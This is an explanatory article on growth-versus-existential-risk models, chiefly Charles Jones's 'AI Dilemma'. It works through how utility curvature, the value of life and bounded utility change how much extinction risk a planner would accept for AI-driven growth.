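# How the choice of utility function changes the verdict on growth versus existential risk

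## The structure that growth-versus-risk models share

Growth-versus-existential-risk models are a small family of economic models about technologies, usually advanced artificial intelligence (AI), that could make people much richer but could also kill everyone. The question is how much existential risk (in most of this work, the risk of human extinction) a society should accept in return for faster growth. Published answers range from almost none to almost any amount. Most of the variation comes from modellers' assumptions about how much people gain from extra consumption, what a year of life is worth, and whether the technology lengthens lives as well as raising incomes.

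Most of the discussion starts from the model in *The A.I. Dilemma*, by the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023). Jones suspects that an AI powerful enough to transform living standards is also the kind most likely to be dangerous, so nobody can simply take the growth and leave the risk. He calls the yearly extinction risks in his examples "completely made up", and he told the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, for *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, that his results neither predict nor prescribe anything. Such models can still show which assumptions the answer depends on, and to see this a reader needs to know the few parts that nearly all of them share.

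### The planner's sum

Each model has a planner, an imagined decision-maker who chooses policy to maximise society's expected welfare. This lets economists ask what would be best for everyone taken together without modelling elections, firms or rivalry between countries.

Flow utility, u(c), is the welfare a person gets in one year from consuming goods and services worth c. To get social welfare, the planner adds up flow utility over everyone alive and over all future years, discounting later years at a rate ρ. When the future is uncertain, the planner calculates expected utility by multiplying the welfare of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the products. The only two outcomes in these models are survival and extinction.

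Births and deaths also affect the discount rate. If the population grows, a planner who counts everybody gives later years more weight because more people will be alive then. Jones therefore uses an effective discount rate of ρ − b + m, where b is the birth rate and m is the death rate. In his baseline, ρ − b and m are each 1 percent, so the effective rate is 2 percent a year. At that rate, an endless stream of constant utility is worth 1/0.02 = 50 years of that utility. At 1 percent it would be worth 100 years, so extinction would destroy twice as much value.

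### Why death counts as zero, and what follows

An expected-utility calculation about survival must assign a utility to death. Rosen (1988), in *The Value of Changes in Life Expectancy*, first set it to an arbitrary constant M, then subtracted M from the utilities of both life and death. This leaves the ranking of life-and-death gambles unchanged, because the ranking depends only on the difference between the two utilities. Modellers can therefore set the utility of death to zero without loss of generality.

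But these models then need a value for how good life is on the same scale, which most of economics never requires. If someone is deciding how much to save, adding 100 to her utility in every year doesn't change her decision, because she gets the 100 whatever she does. The addition does matter in a choice that might kill her, because she would stop getting the 100 if she died.

The value a model assigns to being alive can greatly change how much extinction risk a planner accepts. Suppose two modellers both define utility as the natural logarithm of consumption plus a constant that represents the worth of being alive. Both set today's consumption at 1, so its logarithm is zero, but the first uses a constant of 6 and the second uses 20. A technology would permanently double consumption, with some chance of killing everyone. Doubling consumption adds log 2, about 0.69, to utility in both models.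 The first modeller's planner accepts an extinction risk of up to 1 − 6/6.69, or 10.4 percent, while the second's accepts at most 1 − 20/20.69, or 3.3 percent. The two modellers would give identical advice about saving, insurance or investment, so no evidence from those fields could settle their disagreement.

### A standard utility function and its curvature

Nearly all the models use the same family of utility functions, which economists call CRRA, for "constant relative risk aversion":

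u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ) if γ is not 1

u(c) = ū + log c if γ = 1

The constant ū ("u-bar") plays the same role as the 6 and the 20 above. The other parameter, γ (gamma), is curvature, or how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. An extra dollar is worth c^(−γ), so doubling consumption cuts that value to a half at γ = 1 and to a quarter at γ = 2.

The table shows how much each successive doubling of consumption, starting from today's level, adds to a person's yearly utility. An extra dollar at today's level is worth the same in every row, so utility is measured in the same unit throughout. That unit is one year of today's consumption, with every dollar valued at what the last one is worth.

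| Curvature γ | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling | Limit on all gains together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 1.17 | 1.66 | none |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | none |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 0.094 | 0.023 | 0.5 |

At γ = 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same utility, whether from $20,000 to $40,000 or from $20 million to $40 million. At γ = 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and the gains from all possible doublings total no more than 1. Utility with a finite ceiling is called bounded utility. The CRRA family has such a ceiling only when γ is above 1, because only then is the term c^(1−γ)/(1−γ) negative and shrinking towards zero as consumption grows, which leaves ū as the ceiling. At γ = 1 or below, utility has no ceiling, although at γ = 1 it rises very slowly.

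The family gets its name from choices between gambles. If γ = 1, someone offered an even chance of doubling her consumption or cutting it accepts as long as the bad outcome leaves her at least half of what she has. If γ = 2, she needs to keep at least two-thirds. Hall and Jones (2007), in *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending*, point out that other branches of economics use the same function for other purposes. In macroeconomics, γ determines how willing people are to shift consumption between years. Using a single value of γ for all these purposes is an assumption.

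Hall and Jones also point out that many earlier papers on the value of life left out the constant. Without it, any γ above 1 makes utility negative at every level of consumption, which makes life always worse than death, whose utility is zero. Those papers therefore kept γ between zero and one. A positive ū makes higher values of γ usable, but when γ is 1 or more, there is still some low level of consumption, the zero-utility level, at which the formula makes being alive no better than being dead.

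### What a year of life is worth

Nobody can observe ū directly. Modellers get at it through a ratio that they can tie to data:

v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) · c)

A year of life with consumption c gives utility u(c), and one more dollar of consumption adds u′(c). The ratio u(c)/u′(c) is therefore the value of that year in dollars. Dividing it by c gives v, the value in years of consumption. If v is 6, a year of life is worth six times what a person consumes in it.

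Rosen's key number was the percentage by which utility rises when consumption rises by 1 percent, and v is one divided by that number. A v of 6 therefore means that a 1 percent rise in consumption makes a year of life better by about a sixth of a percent.

The figure of 6 is Jones's, for the United States today, and he takes it from the value of a statistical life (VSL), the rate at which people trade money for small changes in their risk of death, scaled up to one whole life. Suppose each of a thousand people would pay $10,000 to remove a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one of them would be saved, so the VSL is $10 million. Jones applies that figure to a 40-year-old with 40 years left:

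$10,000,000 / 40 = $250,000 for a year of life

$250,000 / $40,000 of yearly consumption = 6.25, which he rounds to 6

Straight division treats the fortieth year from now as equal to the next one. If people discount their own future at 2 percent a year, the same $10 million implies about $365,000 for a year of life and a v of about 9. The VSL itself is also uncertain, and Hall and Jones (2007) reported a range in the literature of about two to nine million dollars. The evidence for the VSL comes from small risks, and extending it to large ones relies on the assumed shape of the utility function.

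For the CRRA family, v(c) = ū·c^(γ−1) + 1/(1−γ), or ū + log c when γ = 1. If we set today's consumption to 1 and today's v to 6, then ū is 6 when γ = 1, 7 when γ = 2 and 6.5 when γ = 3. All three versions give life the same value today but different values once people are richer. The value rises with consumption because richer people have more to lose by dying and less to gain from another dollar, and the curvature γ determines how quickly it rises. If consumption doubles, v goes from 6 to 6.7 when γ = 1 and from 6 to 13 when γ = 2.

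### Two decisions

The models put one of two questions to the planner, and the risk numbers that come out are not directly comparable.

In the first, the technology is a one-off gamble. With probability P it kills everyone at the moment of adoption, and otherwise society gets the benefits. Since extinction contributes zero, the planner accepts if

(1 − P) × welfare with the technology > welfare without it

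The risk cutoff, P*, is the largest acceptable P. It equals 1 minus the ratio of welfare without the technology to welfare with it. A technology that raises total welfare by 10 percent justifies a risk of up to 9.1 percent, and one that doubles it justifies a risk of up to 50 percent. The cutoff approaches 100 percent only if welfare with the technology grows without limit, which a ceiling on utility can prevent.

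The second question is how long to run a technology that is dangerous for every year of use. While it runs, consumption grows at rate g and the yearly risk of extinction is δ. After T years consumption has risen by a factor of e^(gT), and the chance that everyone is still alive is e^(−δT); ten years at 1 percent a year, for instance, leaves a 9.5 percent chance that nobody is. One more year costs the planner a probability δ of losing u(c). It brings a rise in consumption of g·c, worth g·c·u′(c). The planner should therefore continue as long as

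δ × v(c) < g

and should stop when v(c) has risen to g/δ. With v0 = 6, the technology is worth switching on at all only if its growth rate is more than six times its yearly risk.

Jones simplifies this second version by assuming that all the growth and all the danger arrive at once, and that survivors then enjoy the new level of consumption for ever. T therefore measures how much growth and danger society takes on, more than how much calendar time passes. Population and the discount rate drop out because they scale the loss and the gain equally. The discount rate stays in his version of the one-off gamble, because the planner there compares two consumption paths that diverge over time and has to decide how much the later years count.

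Danial Lashkari's *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”* sets out a general form of the problem, in which an action changes the odds between a catastrophe state and a normal one and the planner picks the action with the highest expected utility. Both of Jones's questions fit this form. Lashkari also asks whether human extinction is the same as the death of all individuals. These models treat the two as the same by construction. Jones acknowledges that his planner treats a 10 percent chance of extinction exactly like the certain death of 10 percent of the population, and that many people's instincts differ.

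### Where the models came from

These models come from research on health risks and health spending, not AI. Rosen wanted to value risks such as exposure to carcinogens. Hall and Jones wanted to know why the share of US resources spent on health rose from 5.2 percent in 1950 to 15.4 percent in 2000, and whether the rise was a mistake. They argued that it was not, because a third car adds little for someone who already has two, while an extra year of life adds a full year of utility. It therefore makes sense for people to spend a larger share of their income on staying alive as they grow richer. Hall and Jones projected that the best share to spend on health would exceed 30 percent by the middle of this century.

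Jones (2016), in *Life and Growth*, applied the same reasoning about health budgets to economic growth. Some technologies save lives and others threaten them, and if the value of life rises faster than consumption, a society growing richer may want safety more than further growth. The best growth rate may then be well below the fastest feasible one. Aschenbrenner (2020), in *Existential risk and growth*, extended that framework to extinction and suggested that humanity may be in a "time of perils", able to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to pay for adequate safety.

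*The A.I. Dilemma* followed as a working paper in November 2023, and *American Economic Review: Insights* published it as *The AI Dilemma* in 2024. It was new in considering gains as large as 10 percent annual growth or even infinite consumption. Jones has since turned from whether to use the technology to how much to spend on protection, in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner raise a more basic objection to static versions of the tradeoff, which assume that a society that rejects the technology is perfectly safe.

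## How curvature decides how long to run a risky technology

In the simple model that opens *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones asks how many years, T, society should run a technology that makes consumption grow at rate g and carries a yearly extinction risk of δ. He assumes that all the growth and danger arrive at once, so the planner chooses only T.

### Deriving the stopping rule

Population and the discount rate cancel out, so the planner can simply maximise

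W(T) = e^(−δT) × u(c), where c = c0·e^(gT)

One more year lowers the chance of survival by a fraction δ and raises utility by a fraction g·c·u′(c)/u(c). The planner should stop when the two are equal:

δ = g·c·u′(c) / u(c)

The right-hand side is g divided by v(c), which gives the stopping rule

v(c*) = g/δ

Jones calls g/δ the "A.I. Benefit-Cost" ratio. When γ is 1 or more, v rises with consumption, so the planner gains from running the technology for another year until v reaches g/δ and loses from every year after that.

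Putting the CRRA formula for v(c) into the rule and solving for consumption gives

c* = [(g/δ + 1/(γ−1)) / ū]^(1/(γ−1)) if γ is above 1

c* = exp(g/δ − ū) if γ = 1

T* = (1/g) × log(c*/c0)

and the total risk that the planner accepts is 1 − e^(−δT*).

Suppose γ is 2, growth is 10 percent a year and the yearly risk is 1 percent. If today's consumption is 1 and a year of life is worth 6, then ū is 7. The target consumption is c* = (10 + 1)/7 = 1.57, and its logarithm is 0.452. At 10 percent growth a year, consumption reaches the target in 4.5 years, and the chance that everyone dies in that time is 1 − e^(−0.045), or 4.4 percent.

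### Forty years or four and a half

Jones works out six cases, all with growth of 10 percent a year, compared with the 2 percent that the United States has averaged for 150 years. He picks such a high figure to be generous about the technology's benefits. In the growth models he uses, reaching it would require the number of researchers to grow at least five times as fast as it does now. He says the two values of δ are made up.

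| Curvature γ | Consumption at stopping, δ = 1% (today = 1) | Years of use, δ = 1% | Total extinction risk, δ = 1% | Years of use, δ = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.6 | 40 | 33% | 0 |
| 2 | 1.57 | 4.5 | 4% | 0 |
| 3 | 1.27 | 2.4 | 2% | 0 |

A planner with log utility runs the technology for 40 years and accepts a one-in-three chance of human extinction. If people survive, consumption per person rises 55-fold, from about $40,000 to about $2.2 million. By comparison, American income per person has risen about 18-fold since 1870. Markus' Academy, a Princeton lecture series where Jones presented the model in May 2023, compares the 55-fold rise with all the growth of the last 2,000 years.

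The planner's expected gain is much smaller. With log utility, survivors' utility rises from 6 today to 10, and multiplying 10 by a 67 percent chance of survival gives 6.7. So the planner accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction to raise expected welfare by 12 percent. Stopping after 20 years would raise it by 9 percent, with a total extinction risk of 18 percent. The last 20 years of use nearly double the risk and provide about a fifth of the total gain, but the planner still continues because it maximizes only expected welfare.

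When the yearly risk is 2 percent, g/δ is 5. The value of a year of life, v, is already 6, so the technology is too dangerous to switch on. Jones sets ū so that v is 6 today at every value of γ, and the three versions of the utility function differ only in how v changes as people get richer. So for γ of 1 or more, curvature has no influence on whether to start. That decision depends on whether δ is below g/v0, which is 1.67 percent with these numbers.

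Jones stresses how sensitive the log-utility answer is to the yearly risk, since going from 1 to 2 percent takes the planner from 40 years to none. Under log utility the formula for T* simplifies to

T* = 1/δ − v0/g

With growth of 10 percent and v0 of 6, the second term is 60 years. The first term is the average time until extinction if nobody ever switched the technology off, which is 100 years at a yearly risk of 1 percent. The planner therefore runs the technology for 100 minus 60, or 40 years. At a yearly risk of 1.25 percent the planner runs it for 20 years, and at 1.5 percent for just under seven.

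### How fast the value of life rises

The difference between 40 years and 4.5 years comes entirely from how quickly v rises from 6 to 10. Under log utility, v equals 6 + log c, so it rises by only 0.7 each time consumption doubles. At γ = 2, v equals 7c − 1, so it rises roughly in proportion to consumption. At γ = 3, it rises with the square of consumption.

The table shows v for each year at 10 percent growth. With a yearly risk of 1 percent, each entry is also the expected loss from running the technology for one more year, as a percentage of a year's consumption. The benefit of another year is always 10 percent, so the planner stops when the entry reaches 10.

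| Years of use | Consumption | v at γ = 1 | v at γ = 2 | v at γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 6.2 | 7.5 | 9.2 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 6.5 | 10.5 | 17 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 7.0 | 18 | 48 |
| 20 | 7.4 | 8.0 | 51 | 354 |
| 40 | 54.6 | 10.0 | 381 | 19,376 |

At year 40, when the log-utility planner is only just ready to stop, a year of life at γ = 2 is worth 381 years of consumption. Using the technology for one more year at a 1 percent risk would mean an expected loss of life worth almost four years' consumption, for a gain of a tenth of a year's consumption.

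The rule sets a target level of consumption that doesn't depend on where a society starts, so poorer people with the same utility function run the technology for longer. Jones makes this point about the poorest countries and about low-income Americans, for whom extra consumption is worth more. With γ = 2, a country with a fifth of American consumption would need 20.6 years of 10 percent growth to reach the same target of 1.57, at a total risk of 19 percent, against 4.4 percent for the United States. A worldwide technology imposes the same risk on both countries, and a planner who adds up everybody's welfare has to choose one T for all. Jones's calculation avoids this problem by treating everyone as an average American.

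### Between one and two

Jones's table goes straight from γ = 1, which is log utility, to γ = 2, so it doesn't show how quickly the results become more cautious as γ rises. The same formulas give the results in between, again for growth of 10 percent and a yearly risk of 1 percent.

| Curvature γ | Ceiling on utility (today = 6) | Consumption at stopping | Years of use | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
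| 1 | none | 54.6 | 40 | 33% |
| 1.01 | 106 | 40.6 | 37 | 31% |
| 1.1 | 16 | 9.3 | 22 | 20% |
| 1.25 | 10 | 3.8 | 13.5 | 12.6% |
| 1.5 | 8 | 2.25 | 8.1 | 7.8% |
| 2 | 7 | 1.57 | 4.5 | 4.4% |

The accepted risk falls steeply but continuously as γ rises. About half of the fall from 33 percent to 4.4 percent has happened by γ = 1.12. The blogger harsimony (2024) gives 1.5 as people's measured curvature in *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, and the accepted risk at that value is nearly twice what it is at γ = 2.

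Utility has a ceiling whenever γ exceeds 1, but the ceiling has almost no effect when γ is only slightly above 1. At γ = 1.01 the ceiling is 106, nearly 18 times today's utility, and the planner stops running the technology long before utility gets near it. The planner still accepts a 31 percent chance of extinction, so bounded utility alone doesn't justify a low tolerance for risk in this model. The ceiling matters far more when the technology would provide unlimited consumption at once.

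### Why a safer technology can mean more total risk

A planner offered a safer technology will use it for longer. Whether society ends up safer depends on how much longer, which again depends on curvature.

Multiplying the log-utility formula for T* by δ gives δT* = 1 − δ·v0/g, so the total accepted risk is

1 − exp(−(1 − δ·v0/g))

As the yearly risk falls towards zero, this rises towards 1 − 1/e, or 63 percent. At γ = 2, total risk first rises and then falls. The table shows both cases, with growth still at 10 percent.

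| Yearly risk δ | Log utility: years of use | Log utility: total risk | γ = 2: years of use | γ = 2: total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 6.7 | 9.5% | 0.9 | 1.4% |
| 1% | 40 | 33% | 4.5 | 4.4% |
| 0.5% | 140 | 50% | 11 | 5.3% |
| 0.1% | 940 | 61% | 27 | 2.6% |
| 0.01% | 9,940 | 63% | 50 | 0.5% |

Under log utility, halving the yearly risk more than doubles the years of use, so the total risk of extinction rises. If engineers cut the yearly risk from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, the planner runs the technology for another century and accepts an even chance of extinction. Survivors would then consume 1.2 million times as much as people do today, or about $48 billion a head every year. At γ = 2, halving a small yearly risk adds only about seven years of use, so the total risk roughly halves too. The highest total risk this planner ever accepts is about 5.4 percent, when the yearly risk is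 about 0.59 percent.

The total risk the planner accepts depends on growth and yearly risk only through the ratio g/δ, so tripling growth has the same effect on it as cutting the yearly risk to a third. If the yearly risk is 1 percent, raising growth from 10 to 30 percent raises total risk from 33 to 55 percent under log utility, but only from 4.4 to 4.8 percent at γ = 2. With more curved utility, total risk is fairly insensitive to both growth and yearly risk, which is useful when nobody knows either number.

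For any γ above 1, total accepted risk eventually falls back to zero as the technology gets safer, but it can rise substantially first. At γ = 1.1, it peaks at about 27 percent.

### If the economy also grows without the technology

The planner in this model chooses between growth with danger and no growth at all. Tom Houlden (2024), in *An Extension for EAs and a Summary for Non-economists*, instead let consumption grow at 2 percent a year when the technology is off, and spread the danger over time rather than having it arrive at once. The biggest change in his results was at a curvature of 1.01, where the run fell from the 37 years given by Jones's formula to 15. In one case, a planner who had been willing to use the technology no longer switched it on.

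For exact log utility the new stopping rule is short. If background growth is g0 and the discount rate is ρ, the planner stops when

v(c) = (g − g0)/δ − g0/ρ

The technology's benefit is now only the growth it adds, which is 8 percent rather than 10. The last term is there because extinction destroys a future that would have improved anyway, and that improvement is worth more when the discount rate is lower. With an effective discount rate of 2 percent, the planner stops when v reaches 8 − 1 = 7, which happens after ten years instead of 40, at a total risk of 9.5 percent. With a discount rate of 1 percent, the limit on v is 6, its current value, so a planner with log utility never starts.

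The one-in-three figure depends on both log utility and an alternative without economic growth. Houlden found that background growth made only a modest difference in most of his other cases, so curvature matters more over most of the range. Near γ = 1, though, the two matter about equally.

### Curvature below one

Jones concentrates on γ of 1 or more, as most macroeconomists do. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, include a lower value, 0.7, in the range they test, as a case of low risk aversion.

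The optimal running time keeps rising as γ falls below 1. With growth of 10 percent and a yearly risk of 1 percent, a planner with γ = 0.95 runs the technology for 67 years and accepts a cumulative risk of 49 percent. At γ = 0.91, she runs it for 170 years and accepts a risk of 82 percent, and at 0.9 or below she never stops.

The reason is in the formula for v. When γ is below 1,

v(c) = ū·c^(γ−1) + 1/(1−γ)

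and the first term fades away as consumption grows. The value of a year of life then settles at 1/(1−γ) years of consumption, however rich people become. At γ = 0.7 it settles at 3.3. If that level is below g/δ, or in other words if (1−γ)g is above δ, another year of use is always worth the danger once people are rich enough. At γ = 0.7, a run of 500 years leaves a 0.7 percent chance that anybody is alive, yet expected welfare is about 12,000 times what it is today. A run of 501 years is better still.

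Extinction is certain if the planner never stops running the technology. People in this static model enjoy their consumption only after the danger has passed, so an endless run produces no welfare and is worse than not starting. But every finite run is worse than a slightly longer one, so there is no best T for the planner to choose.

The stopping rule v = g/δ can also mislead when γ is below 1. With γ = 0.7 and a yearly risk of 2 percent, the value of life v starts at 6, above the g/δ ratio of 5, so the first year of use isn't worth the risk. But v falls as people get richer, and it reaches 5 after 15.7 years. The rule is satisfied then, but that is the worst time to stop because expected welfare is at its lowest. After 32 years expected welfare is back above its starting point, and from then on it rises without limit. A planner who looks only one year ahead therefore leaves the technology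 off, even though never turning it off is better over a long enough horizon.

These results come from multiplying tiny probabilities of survival by enormous amounts of utility. After 500 years of 10 percent growth, consumption is about 5 × 10^21 times today's, and the calculation assumes that the same utility function still applies at that level and that no physical limit ever slows growth. The difficulty partly remains when the model is put into real time, so that people consume along the way. Growiec and Prettner note that with positive discounting, early gains from growth can outweigh later extinction even if extinction is certain. In a real-time version, expected welfare is infinite whenever (1−γ)g exceeds the sum of the yearly risk and the discount rate. I think most readers will take this as a reason to distrust the model at low curvature rather than as a reason to run the technology.

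### Whether anyone has log utility

A common objection to the one-in-three result is that people don't take such gambles. The size of the population cancels out of the model, so the planner's gamble is also one that each person should want to take alone. Someone who consumes $40,000 a year would be offered $2.2 million a year for life, with a one-in-three chance of dying immediately. If she has log utility, she accepts, and she would accept any risk up to 40 percent. At γ = 2, she refuses any risk above 14 percent. Few people with ordinary comfortable lives would accept a one-in-three risk of death for that income, and many would refuse a 14 percent risk.

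harsimony offers a comparison from finance. Investors who follow the Kelly criterion, a rule for choosing how much to stake that amounts to maximising log utility, end up with very risky portfolios, possibly because the rule is so sensitive to errors in the estimated odds. harsimony would rather not decide humanity's future with a utility function that is too risky for stock trading. This is suggestive, but the Kelly criterion concerns losing money and not dying, and a rule that does badly when people misjudge the odds may be perfectly good when they know them. (Nobody knows the odds here either, which helps harsimony's case.)

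Jones largely agrees with the objection. In *AI and Economic Growth*, a 2025 talk at the San Francisco Fed, he said he had learned from the result that "I'm not log utility at all", because he would never take a one-in-three chance. He called the exercise a toy model. He quoted risks of 2 percent at γ = 2 and half a percent at γ = 3. These are about half and a quarter of the figures in his paper's table, which is the better guide.

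Jones defends the paper by arguing that any exact answer would depend on parameters nobody can measure precisely, so the models can show which forces matter but can't settle policy. I find this persuasive up to a point. Few economists would have guessed, without doing the calculation, that raising γ from 1 to 1.25, a change too small to worry about in most applications, cuts the acceptable risk of extinction from 33 percent to under 13 percent.

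News reports have not always kept the distinction. Jones has gone on leave from Stanford to work at the AI company Anthropic, but he wrote his papers on AI risk before the move (Platypus Economics, 2026, *How Much Would You Pay to Prevent the AI Apocalypse?*). When the appointment became news, the Argentine report *Riesgo de extinción a cambio de vivir mucho mejor* (Info San Pedro, 2026) quoted his sentence about the one-in-three gamble being optimal but left out the words "with log utility", although it did say that the exercise was theoretical. The Ukrainian site Focus (2026) kept those words but then said that Jones considers a 33 percent chance of extinction acceptable.

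The log-utility row can also be read as a description of the people who will actually decide, which makes its 33 percent figure a warning about who gets to choose. Jones asks beside that figure in his August 2025 slides, "Maybe entrepreneurs are not very risk averse?" Growiec and Prettner prefer γ above 1 for a benevolent planner, but they keep the lower values partly to represent a decision made by a few political leaders or heads of AI laboratories, who they think have unusually little fear of existential risk. They base this on those people's public appearances and life histories, which are thin evidence.

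Anyone who rejects log utility because its answer is repellent is using a judgement about extinction to choose the curvature, so the model can no longer independently support that judgement. The fault may also lie in the assumed value of life rather than the curvature. If a year of life today were worth 9 years of consumption instead of 6, a planner with log utility would stop after ten years, at a risk of 9.5 percent.

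## Very large consumption and the ceiling on utility

The ceiling on utility hardly affects the answer in Jones's first model. It matters much more when the technology is a single gamble with an enormous prize, because the answer then depends on how good life would be at levels of consumption nobody has experienced. Jones's second model covers this case, with a prize of either 10 percent annual growth forever or a "singularity", by which he means immediate infinite consumption.

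### One gamble, then steady growth

If society rejects the technology, consumption grows at 2 percent a year for ever. If society adopts it, everyone dies immediately with probability P, and otherwise consumption grows at the faster rate. People consume along the way, which they don't in the first model. The planner also no longer needs a yearly risk, the number that Jones made up. The model yields a cutoff, P*, which readers can compare with their own estimate of the danger. (For a rough benchmark, harsimony collected a range of people's guesses at the chance of an AI catastrophe and counted a median of 25 percent.)

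Let r be the effective discount rate, which is 2 percent in Jones's baseline, and let today's consumption be 1. For γ above 1, welfare when consumption grows at rate g is

W(g) = ū/r − 1 / [(γ−1) × (r + (γ−1)g)], where ū = v0 + 1/(γ−1)

The first term is the value of living at the ceiling forever. The second is the shortfall from living below it, which faster growth reduces. As before, the cutoff P* is 1 minus the ratio of welfare without the technology to welfare with it.

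At γ = 2, the ceiling on utility is 7, and living at that ceiling forever is worth 7/0.02 = 350. Welfare falls short of this by 25 with growth of 2 percent and by 8.3 with growth of 10 percent. Welfare is therefore 325 without the technology and 341.7 with it, so the cutoff is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9 percent.

The table gives the cutoffs when the technology leaves death rates unchanged. Jones also considers the case where it lengthens lives, which raises the cutoffs a great deal. The rows for 1.01, 2 and 3 are his, and the others were calculated with the same method for values he doesn't report.

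| Curvature γ | P* for 10% growth | P* for infinite consumption at once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 100% |
| 1.01 | 35% | 93.4% |
| 1.1 | 26% | 57% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 17% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% |

The column for 10 percent growth resembles the results of the first model, with a cutoff of about a third near log utility and a few percent at γ = 2. The discount rate, which dropped out of the first model, now matters. If the effective rate falls from 2 to 1 percent, the cutoff falls from 4.9 to 3.5 percent at γ = 2 but rises from 36 to 50 percent under log utility. A lower rate means the planner cares more about the distant future. At γ = 2, that future is nearly as good with ordinary growth as with fast growth, so the planner's main concern is whether it happens at all. Under log utility, the gap between the two growth paths keeps widening, and a more patient planner gives more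 weight to the later years, when the gap is largest.

### What infinite consumption is worth

With infinite consumption, the shortfall disappears and the cutoff simplifies to

P* = 1/(1 + (γ−1)v0) × 1/(1 + (γ−1)g0/r)

where g0 is growth without the technology. The first factor is the share of all possible utility that people don't yet have. At γ = 2 they have 6 out of a possible 7, so the share is one-seventh, or 14 percent. The second factor allows for ordinary growth, which would close part of the gap anyway. With growth and the discount rate both at 2 percent, it is one-half at γ = 2, which brings the cutoff down to 7.1 percent. A more patient planner cares more about the gains that ordinary growth would bring. Jones lowers the effective discount rate to 0.55 percent, and the cutoff at γ = 2 falls to 3.1 percent. As the rate approaches zero, so does the cutoff.

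At γ = 2, infinite consumption justifies only about two percentage points more risk than 10 percent growth does, because 20 years of 10 percent growth already raises utility to 6.86, close to its ceiling of 7. When γ is 1 or below, utility has no ceiling, and the planner accepts any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite consumption. Jones finds this result "unappealing" and notes that this judgment fits with the large economic literature that uses γ above 1.

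In Jones's table, utility at γ = 1.01 has a ceiling, but the planner still accepts a 93.4 percent chance of extinction. His conclusion that a society's tolerance for risk "depends critically on whether flow utility is bounded" is therefore not quite right. In his September 2023 draft, Jones wrote that models with bounded utility remain conservative even when consumption becomes infinite. In the version he published two months later, he limits the claim to models with γ of 2 or more, which the numbers support.

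The ceiling on utility at γ = 1.01 is 106, but consumption would have to rise by a factor of about 4 × 10^27 to bring utility to even half that level. A century of 10 percent growth would raise utility only from 6 to 15.5. The cutoff of 93.4 percent therefore depends almost entirely on levels of consumption that no growing economy would reach for many centuries, if ever. With 10 percent growth, the economy reaches those levels so late that discounting removes most of their value, and the cutoff is 35 percent.

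### Curvature today and the height of the ceiling

In the CRRA family, the single number γ determines both how quickly an extra dollar loses value near today's consumption and what happens to utility as consumption becomes extremely large. Nothing known about people requires one number to determine both. A person might value a second doubling of income as much as the first and still reach a point where more money adds no utility.

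A static version of the gamble makes the difference easy to see. Suppose consumption stays at today's level if society rejects the technology, and jumps at once to its new level if society adopts the technology and survives. For infinite consumption, the cutoff is then just the first factor above:

P* = 1/(1 + (γ−1)v0)

Now compare a planner with log utility up to K times today's consumption and no gain at all beyond that. Utility today is 6 and the most it can ever be is 6 + log K, so the largest risk this planner ever accepts is

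P* = log K / (6 + log K)

The cutoff is 28 percent when K is 10, 40 percent when K is 55, and 70 percent when K is one million. A planner whose gains end at ten times today's consumption will take twice the risk that a planner with γ = 2 will take for infinite consumption. Ordinary growth of 2 percent a year lowers the first planner's cutoff to 17 percent and the second's to 7.1 percent, which increases the ratio between them.

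The two formulas give the same cutoff when log K equals 1/(γ−1). The next table uses this to convert each γ into a cap on log utility.

| Curvature γ | Share of possible utility enjoyed today | Static P* for infinite consumption | Cap on log utility with the same P* (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 6% | 94% | 2.7 × 10^43 |
| 1.1 | 37.5% | 62.5% | 22,000 |
| 1.5 | 75% | 25% | 7.4 |
| 2 | 86% | 14% | 2.7 |
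| 3 | 92% | 7.7% | 1.65 |

For this gamble, choosing γ = 2 is therefore as cautious as believing that nothing beyond 2.7 times today's consumption would make anyone better off. For an American, that is about $108,000 a year, which many people already exceed. Someone who finds such a ceiling implausible has a reason to doubt the 7.1 percent cutoff, even if γ = 2 describes ordinary financial choices well.

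The mismatch can also run the other way. Suppose a planner's utility has a curvature of exactly 2 until consumption doubles and is logarithmic from then on, with no jump in the value of a dollar at the join. This planner would make the same choices as the standard γ = 2 planner about consumption between today's level and twice that, so data on those choices couldn't distinguish the two. But for a 55-fold rise in consumption, this planner's cutoff is 26 percent, compared with 14 percent for the standard planner. It rises to 54 percent for a millionfold rise and 100 percent for infinite consumption.

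A high enough cap on utility makes no difference to decisions about smaller gains. In Jones's first model, with growth of 10 percent and a yearly existential risk of 1 percent, a log-utility planner stops after 40 years, at 54.6 times today's consumption, and accepts a total risk of about one in three. Any cap above that consumption level leaves the decision unchanged. A cap at ten times today's consumption shortens the run to 23 years and lowers the total risk to 21 percent. In both of Jones's models, the answer depends much more on how soon the gains start to run out than on whether a ceiling exists.

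### Should utility have a ceiling at all?

The oldest argument for a ceiling comes from the St Petersburg game. Someone tosses a coin until it lands heads and wins a prize that doubles with each toss. Each extra toss is half as likely to be reached but doubles the prize, so every possible toss adds the same amount to the expected prize, which is therefore infinite. Yet nobody would give up everything they own to play. Log utility solves this version, because each doubling of consumption adds only 0.69 to utility. If the game multiplies the player's consumption by 2 when heads comes on the first toss, by 4 when it comes on the second, and so on, the expected gain in utility is about 1.4.

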